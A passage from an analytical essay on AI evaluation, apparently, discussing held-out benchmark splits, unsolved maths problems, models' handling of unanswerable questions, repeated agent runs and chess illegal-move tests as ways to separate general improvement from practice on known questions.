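If developers only patch known failures, a new model should improve on published questions but hardly at all on new ones of the same kind. If the model has improved generally, it should gain about as much on both. Researchers could test this by writing 200 questions, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private until the next models come out. If accuracy then rose from 30% to 90% on the published half and from 30% to 75% on the private half, general improvement would account for 45 of the 60 points gained on the published half, and practice on those questions for the other 15.

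Unsolved problems are another check, because there is no answer to memorise. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others. The model averaged about three hours of heavy computation per question. Mathematicians need time to check the proofs, and a model may combine known techniques without inventing new ones. But if most of the solutions are correct, recall of published answers cannot explain them. They do fit Marcus's narrower claim, shared by Chollet, that models do best where answers can be checked exactly.

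Tests on neighbouring tasks give mixed results. On the private Witness games, Claude Opus 5 improved by less than on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that practice explains some of the gain and general improvement the rest. Golsefid's variations on Apple's 100 maths problems show a sharper contrast. The two strongest models there, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant sentences, but often answered questions that have no answer. Across the four models tested, these are the shares of such questions that the models correctly refused or flagged:

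| Why the question has no answer | Correctly refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92% to 95% |
| The evidence is fabricated | 78% to 90% |
| The value can't be known yet | 36% to 74% |
| The question refers to something made up | 33% to 67% |
| The premise is impossible | 7% to 8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

General ability didn't help here. Phi-4-mini scored highest, at 0.77, on a measure that combines all five kinds, although it solved only 72% of the ordinary problems. o4-mini solved 98% of them but scored 0.70. The instruction to return a final number may explain some of the failures, but models given the same prompt still objected when information was missing.

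The result doesn't fit either side's explanation well. Critics who credit general improvement would expect better models to notice an impossible premise more often. Skeptics who think developers patch every known failure would expect them to have patched this one, because researchers published a test of false-premise questions in 2023, well before o4-mini appeared. More likely, developers train hardest on what popular benchmarks reward, and those benchmarks seldom reward a refusal. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5.5 did when MathArena asked it to prove false statements.

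Repeated runs of the same task also show whether an agent fails because it made an occasional error or because it lacks the ability. Suppose two agents each complete 50 of 100 tasks in one run. The first always completes the same 50, while the second has an even chance on each task every time. After three runs, the first would still have completed only 50 tasks at least once. The second would have completed about 88 at least once, but only about 12 all three times. A company could safely give the first agent the 50 tasks it can do, but someone would need to check every result from the second.

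Experiments on long puzzles have found both random slips and repeated errors. Meyerson and colleagues used voting to remove GPT-4.1-mini's slips on the Tower of Hanoi, while Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini kept failing at the same few positions in Checker Jumping. These experiments tested single moves in puzzles with exact rules, and agents doing office work may behave differently.

Chess would make a good fixed test for the longer argument. Before GPT-5 came out, Marcus complained that models broke the rules of chess, and he reports that Mathieu Acher, a researcher he relies on for such tests, quickly confirmed that GPT-5 still struggled with them. The rules don't change, a program can detect illegal moves, and no model can memorise every position. Researchers could have each new model play 1,000 games from random legal positions without tools and publish the number of illegal moves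 per game, broken down by how unusual the position was.
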